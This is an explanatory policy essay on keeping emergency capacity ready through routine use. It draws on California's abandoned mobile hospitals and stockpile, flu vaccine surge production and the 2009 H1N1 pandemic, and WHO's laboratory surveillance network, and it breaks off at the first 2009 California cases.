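# Keeping emergency capacity ready through routine peacetime use

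## Why idle emergency capacity gets cut, and the alternatives

Emergency capacity is the people, equipment, stocks, legal powers and contracts that a government needs to respond to a rare, severe event, such as a pandemic or a major earthquake. Governments tend to build it after a disaster or a scare and cut it after it has sat idle for some years. One remedy is to put the same people, plants and stocks to routine use between emergencies. Vaccine makers, public health laboratories and military transport fleets offer examples. The idea is also relevant to the government bodies that now test AI systems, because those bodies may have to respond to an AI emergency at short notice.

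California stopped funding emergency capacity that had no routine use. In 2006, the threat of avian flu led Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger to buy three 200-bed mobile hospitals that could be trucked to a disaster and opened within 72 hours. The state also bought 50 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air), 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 more beds, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020). ABC7 News, a local television station, reported that the whole cache cost $166.5 million. By 2011, the state had a new governor, Jerry Brown, and a $26 billion deficit. The California Governor's Budget for the *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011) removed the $1.7 million a year for storing and maintaining the hospitals, which had never been used. The state also stopped paying $4.1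 million a year to store the supplies. When covid arrived, California released 21 million N95 masks, some past their expiry date, as KFF Health News reported in *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*.

The masks and ventilators are a clearer loss than the hospitals themselves, because it is uncertain how much the hospitals would have helped in 2020. California later acquired five mobile hospitals from the federal government, and KFF Health News reports that they got little use during the pandemic.

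### Why nobody defends it

Upkeep of the hospitals and supplies together cost $5.8 million a year in a state budget of $129 billion, or about one dollar in every 22,000. The hospitals' share, $1.7 million, was a fifth of what the agency that held them, the Emergency Medical Services Authority, received from the state's general fund. The same budget kept the authority's staffing level and its $5.6 million in general-fund grants to local services unchanged. The hospitals were the only part of the authority's spending that the budget cut as a matter of policy, and they had no patients, trainees or grant holders to object.

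The decision was made despite known risks. In *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (Los Angeles Times, 2011), state assembly member Bonnie Lowenthal warned that without maintenance the hospitals would be close to useless in a disaster, because crews would lose time recalibrating instruments and replacing medicines. Mark DeSaulnier, who chaired the senate's budget subcommittee on health, told ABC7 News that people would die in a large earthquake without the hospitals, but he did not expect the legislature to find the money.

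The pattern recurs because storage and maintenance appear in every annual budget, where anyone looking for savings can find them, while the benefit comes in one year out of many, quite possibly under another government. In the other years, nobody can point to anything the money bought. Unlike a clinic with the same budget, stored equipment has no patients to fight for it, only the officials who look after it. In 2013 the head of the California agency told senators that his staff had been "scraping together funds" for two years and had moved Southern California's only mobile hospital north to save money, the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013) reported.

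The state offered the supplies to counties and charities, but it restricted their use and provided no money for storage, so a county that accepted would have taken on an idle reserve of its own. According to a Hoover Institution commentary, California did not restore the stockpile when its revenues recovered. The state bought supplies again during Covid, and by late 2024, with deficits back, it was trimming them. It kept much more this time. KFF Health News counted 101 million masks, which is above the state's own 90-day guideline.

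During the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, the US government handed out large quantities of medical supplies from its reserve, the Strategic National Stockpile, and Congress never appropriated the money to replace them. The National Academies, in *Building Resilience into the Nation's Medical Product Supply Chains* (2022), observe that support for storing goods that may never be used can wane between emergencies. They argue for giving local health officials more responsibility for managing stocks, partly because those officials would be strong advocates for restocking.

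Elections may add to the pressure to cut idle capacity. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with the results of five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, in more than 3,000 US counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. Their regressions compared each county with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes in each year. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly $27,000 of relief for each extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, yet they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 over its lifetime.

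The often-quoted $15 figure does not apply to emergency capacity. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training and contingency planning, and found no significant effect on later damage. They measured damage to property and crops, so their result would not include lives saved by a faster response. The $15 figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project may well return less.

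Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief paid directly to individuals, but not for collective relief such as debris removal. A service that people use every week is arguably closer to a direct payment than a warehouse is, although Healy and Malhotra did not test that.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters do not care about prevention, which it defines to include preparedness. In large national surveys, most respondents supported prevention even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief, and real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. The paper suggests that voters seldom hear about prevention spending and so cannot reward it. These findings can be consistent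 with the county results, since people can favour preparedness in a survey and still fail to notice when a government pays for it. Either way, politicians gain few votes by funding capacity that nobody sees.

### Three ways to hold capacity

Suppose a government wants a factory that can fill 100,000 vials of vaccine a week in an emergency. It can build and test the plant, then leave it unused (an idle reserve). It can pay a company every year to keep such a plant available, whether or not it is ever needed (paid standby). Or it can arrange for the plant to fill, say, 70,000 vials of ordinary vaccine every week and switch over in an emergency (routine use). In that case, the spare capacity of 30,000 vials a week is the margin, and the surge ratio, emergency output divided by routine output, is about 1.4. Conversion is the switch to emergency production. To get all 100,000 vials for the emergency,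 somebody has to order the plant to stop filling ordinary vaccines.

| | Idle reserve | Paid standby | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | Storage, maintenance and replacement, with no income to set against them | A fee that covers what the owner gives up by keeping the line available | The margin; customers pay for the rest |
| Speed of activation | Slow for a factory, which must hire staff and requalify equipment; quick for stock in good condition | As quick as the contract demands, if the owner has kept crew and supplies | Quick for the margin, slower for whatever routine work must first clear |
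| Decay | Skills and medicines go first, buildings last | Depends on whether the owner runs the line | Slow for tasks that the routine work exercises, unchecked for the others |
| Political protection | Weak, since it has no users | Lasts as long as the contract | Users would notice a closure, though they may not notice a shrinking margin |

The costs depend on what the government holds in reserve. The National Academies point out that a stockpile of finished goods is available at once, but the government must pay the full cost of making the goods in advance, plus storage. Spare production capacity postpones spending on materials and labour until the emergency, but the goods take longer to arrive. The National Academies also judge that it would be enormously expensive for a government to keep its own factories idle. Low cost alone is not much protection against cuts. California's cache was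 cheap by comparison, and the state cut it even though annual upkeep was only about 3.5 percent of the purchase price.

These arrangements can also be combined. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* lists the options California was considering in 2012, after the cut, for keeping its hospitals at a lower cost. One was to extend a deal in which the manufacturer, Blu-Med, waived its $1 million annual fee in return for the right to lease two of the three hospitals to other governments. The leased hospitals would have been used and earned income, but California could have counted on having only one hospital in the state when an earthquake struck. Another option was to lengthen the set-up time from under three days to five or seven, which would have left the hospitals idle and made them slower to deploy.

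### Two claims for routine use

People who recommend routine use tend to argue both that capacity with daily users survives budget cuts and that daily work keeps people and machines ready, since skills fade and equipment drifts out of calibration without use. The first claim is political and the second is practical, and either can be true without the other.

Public health staff in California did useful everyday work and were able to respond to an emergency, but this did not protect their jobs. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Officials long warned funding cuts would leave California vulnerable to pandemic* (2020) includes a second-hand account from Sacramento County that many of the health workers who deployed against H1N1 flu in 2009 had just received layoff notices.

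Routine use can also keep the factory open but leave it unprepared for an emergency. If its routine work is bottling saline, sales to hospitals will keep it open, but after ten years its staff will know little about handling vaccine. A plant that works well can also be too busy to take on emergency production. According to *Beat Tomorrow’s Pandemic Today*, an opinion piece on the site of the speakers' agency WWSG, the United States had no spare capacity for making antibody drugs when covid struck, and manufacturers had to move the production of other critical drugs to Europe to free the lines.

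Each of the following cases therefore needs separate judgments on the political claim and the practical claim. The political claim can only be properly tested in lean years, when a treasury is looking for savings. Testing the practical claim requires a real or rehearsed activation in which someone measured what the capacity delivered.

### What "warm base" means

The term "warm-base manufacturing" obscures some of the disagreement about routine use. Acambis, which made a smallpox vaccine, used the term in 2007 for the work it wanted a US government contract to do. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Acambis brings smallpox vaccine production in-house* (2007) explains it as a constant state of production, kept up through annual manufacturing runs. The trade publication BioWorld similarly described it as steady operation instead of making batches order by order. Acambis won the contract the next year, worth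 $425 million over ten years. The contract committed the company to at least nine million doses a year from the third year, and the government could buy up to 39 million from the fifth year, as BioCentury reported in *Acambis gets $425M CDC contract, proposes offering* (2008).

The National Academies use "warm basing" more loosely, for a plant in partial readiness with either the supplies or the trained staff in place. In the WWSG piece, a warm base is a plant that the government builds, mothballs and switches on when a threat appears, which is nearly the opposite of what Acambis was selling. Because the term's meaning varies, it helps to check whether the plant is making anything. It is clearer to use "warm capacity" only for capacity that regular use keeps in working order, and to call a mothballed plant an idle reserve.

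Some writers hold that only plants already running at scale can respond in time. The WWSG piece calls for such "hot" facilities and points to Emergent BioSolutions, whose plant the government had supported as a precaution against pandemic flu. When Emergent had to make Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine, it had problems with scale and quality. An internal government analysis found that the company had struggled for years to attract and keep specialised staff. The Center for Global Development reaches a similar view in *Assessing Global Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity*, which draws on 17 studies and five interviews. Scaling up a running line takes less time than reopening a mothballed factory, which has to requalify its equipment, rebuild its supply chains, rehire or retrain its staff and start again with regulators.

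This argument is persuasive for vaccines and other biological products, and it is a strong reason not to rely on a mothballed plant. It is weaker for masks or tents, which need little more than storage and replacement. It also does not establish how much production is enough. Emergent's troubles show that a poorly staffed plant can fail, but not whether an annual production run like Acambis's would have prevented the failure.

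A plant running at full capacity also has none to spare for an emergency. The Center for Global Development wants factories that are producing "just not at full tilt". It notes that manufacturers earn more by selling more, and that no mechanism rewards them for holding capacity back. The WWSG piece suggests paying firms to overbuild, or to keep frozen stocks of their ordinary drugs so that they can hand over a production line without causing a shortage. Either way, someone has to pay for capacity that routine customers do not need.

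### The questions a designer must answer

Whoever sets up such an arrangement has five questions to settle, and they are best taken in order, because each answer narrows the next.

1. Which routine work will the capacity do? It should exercise the skills and equipment that the emergency will demand, and it should have users who would complain if it stopped.
2. How much margin will the routine work leave? Without any, every emergency order displaces an ordinary one from the first day. A large margin starts to look like an idle reserve, and a treasury will treat it as one.
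3. Who orders conversion, on what evidence, and which routine work stops? The National Academies suggest publishing in advance the events that would trigger emergency purchases at special prices, so that firms know when to expect the call.
4. Who pays? Routine customers will cover what they use. The margin has no customer, and its cost falls on a public budget unless a contract or a regulation puts it somewhere else.
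5. How will anyone know that the capacity is ready? The National Academies warn that waiting for an emergency to evaluate a stockpile is too late, and propose periodic audits of the firms that hold it. A harder test is unannounced activation, in which the government calls up the capacity without warning and measures what arrives and how soon.

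## Matching routine work to the emergency in flu vaccine production

Flu vaccine production is one of the closest matches between routine and emergency work. Manufacturers make a new seasonal vaccine every year, and in a flu pandemic most of the same plants would make the pandemic vaccine with the same equipment. Sales of seasonal vaccine keep the plants open between pandemics.

The World Health Organization (WHO) surveys manufacturers every few years to estimate how much pandemic vaccine they could make. Taaffe, Goldin and colleagues report in *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2023* that the world's plants could make 1.53 billion doses of seasonal vaccine a year, or between 4.13 billion and 8.26 billion doses of pandemic vaccine, which is 2.7 to 5.4 times as many. The increase comes from spreading the same amount of vaccine material over more doses,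 and it holds only under favourable assumptions.

### How flu vaccine is made

Twice a year, WHO recommends which flu strains the next seasonal vaccine should contain, drawing on a worldwide network of laboratories that track the viruses. A few specialised laboratories then prepare a seed virus for each strain, usually by crossing it with a laboratory strain that grows well in eggs. Manufacturers inject the seed virus into fertilised hens' eggs, let it multiply, and then harvest, kill and purify it. This gives them bulk antigen, the material that provokes the immune response, which consists mainly of haemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the virus. Manufacturers measure the antigen's strength, blend the strains and fill vials or syringes. Regulators then release the vaccine for distribution.

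About 89 percent of the world's seasonal flu vaccine capacity relies on eggs. Some of the other plants grow the virus in mammalian cells, so they don't depend on the egg supply and can scale up faster. Others make a recombinant vaccine, which requires only the virus's genetic sequence. They insert the haemagglutinin gene into an insect virus and infect insect cells with it, and the cells produce the haemagglutinin protein.

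Rockman, Laurie and Barr estimate in *Pandemic Influenza Vaccines* (2020) that the starting material for a recombinant vaccine takes two to three weeks to make. That is three to four weeks less than it took to prepare and test a seed virus for egg-based production in 2009. Much of the time saved is lost later, because every type of vaccine has to pass similar tests before release.

A pandemic vaccine goes through the same stages, and growing, purifying, filling and shipping it are familiar work. The differences lie mostly in the preparation and testing:

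- Most plants cannot safely handle a dangerous virus, so laboratories must first show, partly through tests on ferrets, that the seed virus is weak enough.
- Nobody knows in advance how much antigen a dose needs or whether people will need two doses, and regulators may demand clinical trials to find out.
- The vaccine contains one strain, while a seasonal vaccine contains three or four.
- It may contain an adjuvant, an additive that strengthens the immune response so that each dose needs less antigen. Most seasonal vaccines do without one.
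- Somebody has to decide when plants should stop making seasonal vaccine.

### Turning seasonal doses into pandemic doses

Suppose a plant can make 100 million doses of a three-strain seasonal vaccine a year. Each dose normally contains 15 micrograms of antigen per strain, or 45 micrograms in all, so the plant can make 4.5 kilograms of antigen a year. The table shows how much pandemic vaccine the plant could make with that capacity if the pandemic virus grew as well as the seasonal ones.

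| Pandemic vaccine | Antigen per dose | Doses a year | Surge ratio | People covered at two doses each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same antigen as a seasonal strain | 15 micrograms | 300 million | 3 | 150 million |
| Same, with adjuvant | 7.5 micrograms | 600 million | 6 | 300 million |
| Twice the antigen | 30 micrograms | 150 million | 1.5 | 75 million |
| Twice the antigen, with adjuvant | 15 micrograms | 300 million | 3 | 150 million |
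| Six times the antigen | 90 micrograms | 50 million | 0.5 | 25 million |

The adjuvant rows follow WHO's assumption that an adjuvant halves the antigen needed. The last row is a realistic possibility. *The 2015 global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccine* (McLean, Goldin and colleagues, 2016) reports that some vaccines against H5N1, an avian flu virus, needed 90 micrograms of antigen to be effective. A good adjuvant can greatly change the result. *Global production capacity of seasonal and pandemic influenza vaccines in 2019* (Sparrow, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes licensed H5N1 vaccines with an adjuvant that contain only 3.75 or 7.5 micrograms of antigen, although people need two doses.

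WHO applies the same method to the whole world. When a manufacturer gives no estimate for a single-strain vaccine, Taaffe and colleagues multiply its seasonal capacity by the number of strains in its seasonal vaccine, which is three or four. They double the result for the four manufacturers that have access to a suitable adjuvant. This gives a best case of 8.26 billion doses. The moderate case assumes that the pandemic strain needs twice as much antigen, which halves the total to 4.13 billion.

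The best case relies heavily on those four manufacturers. Even if every plant in the world made four-strain vaccine, multiplying 1.53 billion by four would give only 6.1 billion doses. Most of the remaining 2.1 billion probably comes from the adjuvant.

If everyone needs two doses, the best case covers 4.13 billion people, about half of the world's population in 2023. The moderate case covers 2.07 billion, or about a quarter.

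These totals are for twelve months of production at full scale, but Taaffe and colleagues expect the first doses only four to six months after production starts. In the best case, full output is about 690 million doses a month. If the first doses appeared after five months and every plant then ran at full rate, the world would have about 4.8 billion doses one year after the start, enough to give two doses to 30 percent of the population. In the moderate case, there would be enough for 15 percent. Both percentages are overestimates, since plants would take some months to reach full output.

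Making more doses from the same antigen also creates more work for the filling lines. In the best case, they would have to fill more than five times as many doses as in a full seasonal year. Three quarters of manufacturers told WHO they would have enough filling capacity, but GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* (2011), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes filling as a bottleneck. The US government planned to spend about $50 million on a network of filling plants after the 2009 pandemic.

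Taaffe and colleagues also acknowledge assuming that manufacturers can switch at once, that the new virus grows as well as seasonal strains, that hens stay healthy, and that staff, vials and transport are available. An immediate switch is particularly doubtful for the 13 manufacturers that supply both hemispheres, because they have little time between seasons. Only 20 of the 32 manufacturers sent new information, two of those gave no capacity estimate, and the survey team filled the gaps mostly with figures from 2019. In the 2015 survey, McLean and colleagues found that some manufacturers had assumed an unlimited supply of eggs, while others had counted only the eggs they could expect to get.

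### The Global Action Plan

WHO began to build this capacity deliberately in 2006, after H5N1 had raised fears of a pandemic. Its ten-year Global Action Plan for Influenza Vaccines aimed for enough vaccine to give 70 percent of the world's population two doses within six months of manufacturers receiving the virus.

The plan promoted seasonal vaccination, new production capacity and research into better vaccines. *Sustaining Local Production of Influenza Vaccines* (2025) reports that WHO wanted more people to have seasonal vaccine both for its own sake and to sustain capacity for a pandemic. A related programme helped 14 manufacturers in developing countries set up or improve production, and nine of them gained approval for a vaccine. In 2023, six manufacturers from the programme held about 14 percent of the world's seasonal capacity and 7 percent of its pandemic capacity.

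| Year | Seasonal capacity (billion doses a year) | Pandemic capacity, best case (billion doses a year) | Surge ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.0 |
| 2011 | 1.42 | 4.26 | 3.0 |
| 2013 | 1.50 | 6.18 | 4.1 |
| 2015 | 1.47 | 6.37 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | 1.48 | 8.31 | 5.6 |
| 2023 | 1.53 | 8.26 | 5.4 |

Seasonal capacity almost tripled by 2011 and has barely grown since. Pandemic capacity still almost doubled between 2011 and 2023, because the surge ratio rose. It rose because many manufacturers switched from three-strain to four-strain vaccine, which takes a third more antigen per dose, and because more manufacturers gained access to adjuvants. In 2015, two large companies with adjuvants had about a sixth of the seasonal capacity but nearly a third of the pandemic capacity.

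Some of this gain may now be lost. In September 2023, WHO recommended dropping one of the four strains, which has probably died out, and countries have begun to buy only three-strain vaccine. Each three-strain dose takes a quarter less antigen. Unless manufacturers sell more doses to compensate, they will need less antigen capacity for routine work, and some may decide not to keep the excess.

The plan missed its target, which Sparrow and colleagues calculate at 10.92 billion doses in 2019. Best-case capacity that year was 8.31 billion doses, and plants would have needed twelve months to make them instead of the targeted six.

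### The 2009 pandemic

The 2009 H1N1 pandemic tested whether seasonal flu vaccine plants could supply vaccine in an emergency. Laboratories first detected the virus on 15 April, and manufacturers had two usable seed viruses by the end of May. On 11 June, WHO declared a pandemic, which signaled companies to switch from seasonal to pandemic vaccine. The US government bought more than 190 million doses from five manufacturers, which used the same methods as for their seasonal vaccine.

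US officials had planned to have 160 million doses available in October. The Washington Times (2009) reported that manufacturers had produced only 24.8 million by the end of that month. Infections also peaked in October. Thomas Frieden, head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, told Congress that "we should have been more skeptical" about the estimates. By May 2010, about 81 million Americans had received the vaccine. Poorer countries had to wait for donations, which began to arrive in December 2009.

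Outsourcing-Pharma's *US gov support needed for overhaul of vacc production* (2010) reported that President Obama's council of science advisers, PCAST, reviewed the delays and blamed the technology rather than the people who used it. The second US wave began 18 weeks after the need for a vaccine was declared, according to PharmTech (2010). Production took 26 weeks, according to another PharmTech article on the same review.

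Even a flawless campaign would probably have been late. Sparrow and colleagues estimate that getting from identifying a pandemic strain to the first doses takes 23 to 24 weeks when everything goes well. This count and the one for 2009 may not start on the same day, but they suggest that manufacturers in 2009 were only a few weeks slower than the egg process allows. Routine production had prepared them to work at roughly their normal speed, which was too slow for the autumn wave. *Obama's science advisors outline plan for faster pandemic vaccine*, from CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, similarly reports that the egg-based system had been adequate for seasonal vaccine but fell short in the pandemic.

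Several problems arose in steps that differed from seasonal practice. Rockman and colleagues, two of whom worked for the vaccine maker Seqirus, report that a seed virus built from cloned genes failed when laboratories tried to grow it in eggs. The standard way of preparing haemagglutinin for the potency test unexpectedly broke the protein down, though one British laboratory solved this without much delay. Regulators also required trials in adults and children to settle the dose, which Rockman and colleagues say delayed large quantities of vaccine until November or later.

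The WHO surveys do not support another common explanation for the shortfall, poor growth in eggs, for the campaign as a whole. McLean and colleagues state that H1N1 yielded as much as seasonal strains. The first batches may still have done worse than later ones.

The United States also bought adjuvant as a precaution but did not use it. Canada and European countries used vaccines with adjuvant, which worked as well with a half or a quarter of the antigen, so American manufacturers could in principle have made more doses from their early supply. There was some reason for caution, because some Swedish children developed narcolepsy after receiving a vaccine with one of these adjuvants. Years of routine adjuvant use would have given regulators more evidence about such risks before the emergency.

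### When to stop making seasonal vaccine

A plant cannot make seasonal and pandemic vaccine at the same time, so switching to pandemic vaccine immediately stops seasonal production. Manufacturers that switch too early may leave people without seasonal vaccine because of a pandemic that never comes, but waiting too long loses weeks of pandemic production. Manufacturers also have contracts to supply seasonal vaccine, and seasonal flu may still be circulating in some countries.

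In 2009, the signal to switch to pandemic vaccine production came eight weeks after the first detection, when WHO declared a pandemic. WHO had declared an international public health emergency seven weeks earlier, on 25 April. Rockman and colleagues suggest that an emergency declaration might be enough to start the switch next time. That would save time but produce more false alarms.

It is also unclear who has the authority to order the switch. Of 57 countries with pandemic plans, 55 rely on a WHO declaration to activate them, but only 13 have plants. Rockman and colleagues expect that the governments of countries with plants will most likely decide, and warn that separate national decisions could make global coordination difficult or impossible. By 2020, WHO had held three meetings on the switch without settling how it would work. Seasonal production does not help resolve this, because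 manufacturers never have to abandon it in an ordinary year.

### Falling demand, eggs and geography

Seasonal sales have protected the plants well so far. Capacity has stayed at about 1.5 billion doses since 2011, even though there was no pandemic flu for most of that time. This supports the claim that capacity survives when it has regular customers. Small producers have been less secure. Six small plants stopped making flu vaccine between 2015 and 2019, although seven new producers replaced them.

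Demand is now falling. Manufacturers distributed 679 million doses in 2023, down from 797 million in 2021, according to IFPMA, the international drug makers' federation. The 2023 total was 44 percent of what the plants could make. The other 850 million doses may not all be available in an emergency, because manufacturers order eggs and supplies to match expected sales. McLean and colleagues describe one manufacturer in the Americas whose capacity fell by 60 million doses, with no change to its plant, because it ordered fewer eggs when demand dropped. It could not count on getting those eggs back in a pandemic.

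If falling sales lead manufacturers to close production lines, pandemic capacity will fall by more doses than seasonal capacity. Under WHO's method, each lost dose of three-strain vaccine removes three pandemic doses from the best-case estimate, or six if the manufacturer has an adjuvant.

Dependence on eggs is a more awkward weakness, because an avian flu that caused the pandemic could also kill the hens. Egg-based production would account for 84 percent of pandemic capacity, up from 79 percent in 2019. Only 53 percent of manufacturers expected to have enough eggs and other supplies to reach full output, and 44 percent had procedures for obtaining them out of season.

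Cell-based and recombinant vaccines avoid this problem, and the US government has promoted them for years, but the routine market gives manufacturers little reason to switch. The White House's *Vaccinology Backgrounder* notes that seasonal vaccine is a commodity with a small profit margin, which discourages expensive improvements. According to CIDRAP's *President's advisory group looks to speed up flu vaccine* (2010), Harold Varmus, who helped lead the PCAST review, called seasonal flu "a useful test bed" but said that change was hard in a large, established industry. Routine production has thus kept plants open while preserving a method that is too slow for a pandemic.

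The location of the plants also matters. The 41 plants are in 19 countries, none of them in WHO's African region. High-income countries have 18 percent of the world's population but 80 percent of pandemic capacity. During Covid, 104 countries restricted exports of vaccines or their ingredients, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity* (2025), a paper by employees of the vaccine maker Sanofi and a company called MARIMA. Under contracts with WHO, 15 manufacturers have promised it about 11 percent of future pandemic production for countries in need. The Center for Global Development notes that Africa has comparatively good filling capacity but little antigen, so new filling plants alone would not solve the problem.

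The usual reply is to vaccinate more people every year. Sanofi has an obvious interest in this, but WHO researchers also recommend it. It could help with distribution too. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* reports that, a year after Covid vaccines arrived, countries with flu vaccination programmes had vaccinated an average of 47 percent of their people, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. Some of that difference surely reflects wealth and early access to vaccine. More seasonal vaccination would do little to speed up the slow start or reduce the dependence on eggs.

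### Preparing for H5N1

H5N1 had spread widely among wild birds and US dairy and poultry farms by January 2025. If it caused a pandemic, manufacturers would probably need to supply two doses per person. The United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and several EU countries have stockpiled H5N1 vaccine, signed contracts for vaccine to match the eventual pandemic strain, or done both. Most countries have no such contract and would have to wait until manufacturers had supplied those that do.

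The stockpiles are mainly for frontline workers, since vaccine expires and few governments would pay to keep enough for everyone. They also help only if governments correctly guess which virus will cause the pandemic. Governments already held H5N1 vaccine in 2009, but could not use it because the pandemic virus was H1N1.

Preparing the early steps in advance may be better value. WHO's laboratories keep a collection of seed viruses for flu strains that might cause a pandemic, which could save several weeks if one of those strains does. Sparrow and colleagues estimate that also making trial vaccines and testing them in people could shorten the timeline by 15 weeks and deliver the first vaccine in about three months. These savings are uncertain, because a virus can change enough that a vaccine based on an earlier version gives little protection.

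Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, which many countries used against Covid, could be quicker to produce. Taaffe and colleagues found several mRNA flu vaccines in advanced trials, but no licensed ones to count. Annual sales of mRNA flu vaccine would give the plants the routine work that egg-based plants already have. But progress partly depends on public money, and *Balancing Innovation and Equity* warned in October 2025 that US funding cuts would harm flu vaccine development.

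### A test of fit

Flu vaccine suggests a general way to check whether routine work prepares people and plants for an emergency. A planner can list every link in the chain, from the first alarm to the last delivery, and put these questions to each one:

1. Do people perform this task in routine work?
2. Do they perform it at anything like the volume the emergency would demand?
3. Could they start at any time of year, without waiting for the next routine cycle?
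4. Would the emergency itself take away something they need?

| Link | What seasonal work exercises | What it leaves untried |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the strain | Regular selection, twice a year | A choice outside the normal schedule |
| Preparing seed virus | Making a virus that grows well | Handling and weakening a dangerous virus |
| Setting the dose | Very little, since the dose is standard | Trials of dose size and number of doses |
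| Making antigen | Nearly all of the production process | Production out of season or with infected flocks |
| Adding adjuvant | Use by a few manufacturers | Use by most of the industry |
| Filling | The process itself | Up to five times the number of doses |
| Testing and release | Checks on familiar products | Approval of an unfamiliar vaccine under time pressure |
| Conversion | Nothing | The order to stop seasonal production |
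| Distribution | Delivery to the usual buyers | Vaccination of a whole population |

Ordinary flu seasons had given American state and local officials no practice with the system used to distribute vaccine in the 2009 pandemic. Clinics and pharmacies receive flu vaccine every year, but private buyers purchase most of it. For the pandemic, the federal government bought all of the vaccine, divided it among the states by population and sent it out through a central distributor with a minimum order of 100 doses. State and local officials generally liked the central distributor but found the minimum order a problem.

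The planner then has to find another way to exercise each step that routine production doesn't test, such as running trials before a pandemic, keeping a standing supply of eggs or rehearsing the order to switch to pandemic vaccine. Such rehearsals are rare. In the survey reported in *Sustaining Local Production of Influenza Vaccines*, seven of 11 local manufacturers had helped with national pandemic planning, but only one had taken part in a simulation. The sample was small and excluded multinational companies, which may rehearse more often.

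## Everyday laboratory testing as outbreak detection and surge testing

WHO chooses flu vaccine strains with the help of a laboratory network, the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS), which dates from 1952. Its laboratories test patients' samples year-round, and the same tests can reveal a flu virus that has never spread among people before.

### From a clinic swab to a vaccine strain

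A sample passes through the network in these steps:

1. A clinic or hospital takes swabs from some of its patients with flu-like illness and sends them to a laboratory.
2. A national influenza centre, the laboratory that represents a country in the network, tests the swabs by polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of genetic material until there is enough to detect. One part of the test picks up any influenza A virus. Other parts pick up only the subtypes that circulate in people, currently H1N1 and H3N2.
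3. If the first part is positive and the others are negative, the virus is "unsubtypable". Often the swab just contains too little virus, but sometimes the virus has come from an animal.
4. The centre reports its counts to FluNet, a shared database. It ships a selection of ordinary viruses, and any that it cannot subtype, to one of the seven collaborating centres that WHO lists, which are larger laboratories with more specialised equipment.
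5. The collaborating centre reads the virus's genes and checks whether antibodies against the current vaccine strain still recognise it.
6. Experts from these laboratories review the results at WHO's twice-yearly strain meeting.

WHO's agenda (2026) for September's routine meeting also included a review of H5 and other animal flu viruses, to decide whether laboratories should prepare new seed viruses in case of a pandemic. The meeting ended with WHO's *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2026), which set out the vaccine strains for the southern hemisphere's 2027 season.

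Staadegaard (2023), in *The impact of the SARS‐CoV‐2 pandemic on global influenza surveillance*, counted 146 national influenza centres in 123 countries. By February 2026, the network had more than 150 laboratories in 130 countries, according to a WHO official. In 2017, the laboratories tested about 3.5 million specimens, or 67,000 a week, according to WHO's factsheet *Global Influenza Surveillance & Response System*. They sent about 40,000 to collaborating centres, which analysed about 10,000 viruses in detail and developed 45 candidate vaccine viruses.

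### Why laboratories keep sending samples

This work has a deadline every six months, when strains are chosen for the flu vaccine. Flu viruses change constantly, so samples from two years ago are of little use in choosing next year's strains. A country that stops sending viruses has less influence on whether the vaccine matches what its people catch. Health ministries also use the results at home. *United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention support for influenza surveillance* (McCarron, Kondor and colleagues, 2022) reports that 36 of the countries that CDC supported had estimates of how much illness flu caused, and that governments used such estimates to justify starting or expanding vaccination.

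This incentive is weaker for countries that get little of the vaccine. During the H5N1 scare of the 2000s, Indonesia refused to share its virus samples with WHO because it expected other countries to get the resulting vaccines. In 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which the National Academies' *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines* (2022) describes as a formal but nonbinding agreement. Countries that share potential pandemic viruses are entitled to benefits such as timely access to vaccine. Companies that use the network's viruses contribute products and money, and some of the money pays for surveillance in poorer countries, so vaccine sales help pay for the sampling. Nearly half of the 64 countries McCarron and colleagues studied had received some of this funding.

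Even so, 31 percent of WHO's member states did not routinely report to FluNet in 2016–2017, according to the National Academies. Sampling is also very uneven among participating countries. McCarron and colleagues calculated how many specimens a region must test to reliably find a rare virus. If a fraction *p* of specimens contains the virus, the chance that *n* specimens include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a virus in one specimen per thousand, their threshold is 3,838 specimens, which gives about a 98 percent chance of including at least one positive. The table applies the formula to their weekly averages for CDC-supported countries from 2013 to 2021.

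| Region | Specimens tested a week | Chance that a week's specimens include the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Asia | 10,952 | Almost 100% |
| Southern Asia | 895 | 59% |
| South East Asia | 315 | 27% |
| Middle Africa | 27 | 3% |

These chances are optimistic because they assume random sampling and a test that always detects the virus. The gap in South East Asia is worrying because the region supplied more unusual variants of seasonal flu than any other. Shipping samples onward is often a bigger constraint than testing them. In 2019, only eight of 17 regions sent collaborating centres the 100 specimens needed to reliably spot less rare variants before the vaccine meeting. A sample of the world's viruses can be enough for choosing seasonal vaccines, but early warning of a pandemic depends on sampling the place where it starts.

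### The first California cases in 2009

The first two patients known to have the 2009 pandemic virus were children in southern California who had mild illnesses and recovered. A nine-year-old girl in Imperial County fell ill on 28 March and a ten-year-old boy in San Diego County two days later. According to CDC's *Swine Influenza A (H1N1) Infection in Two Children* (2009), neither had contact with pigs, and flu activity in the area was falling.

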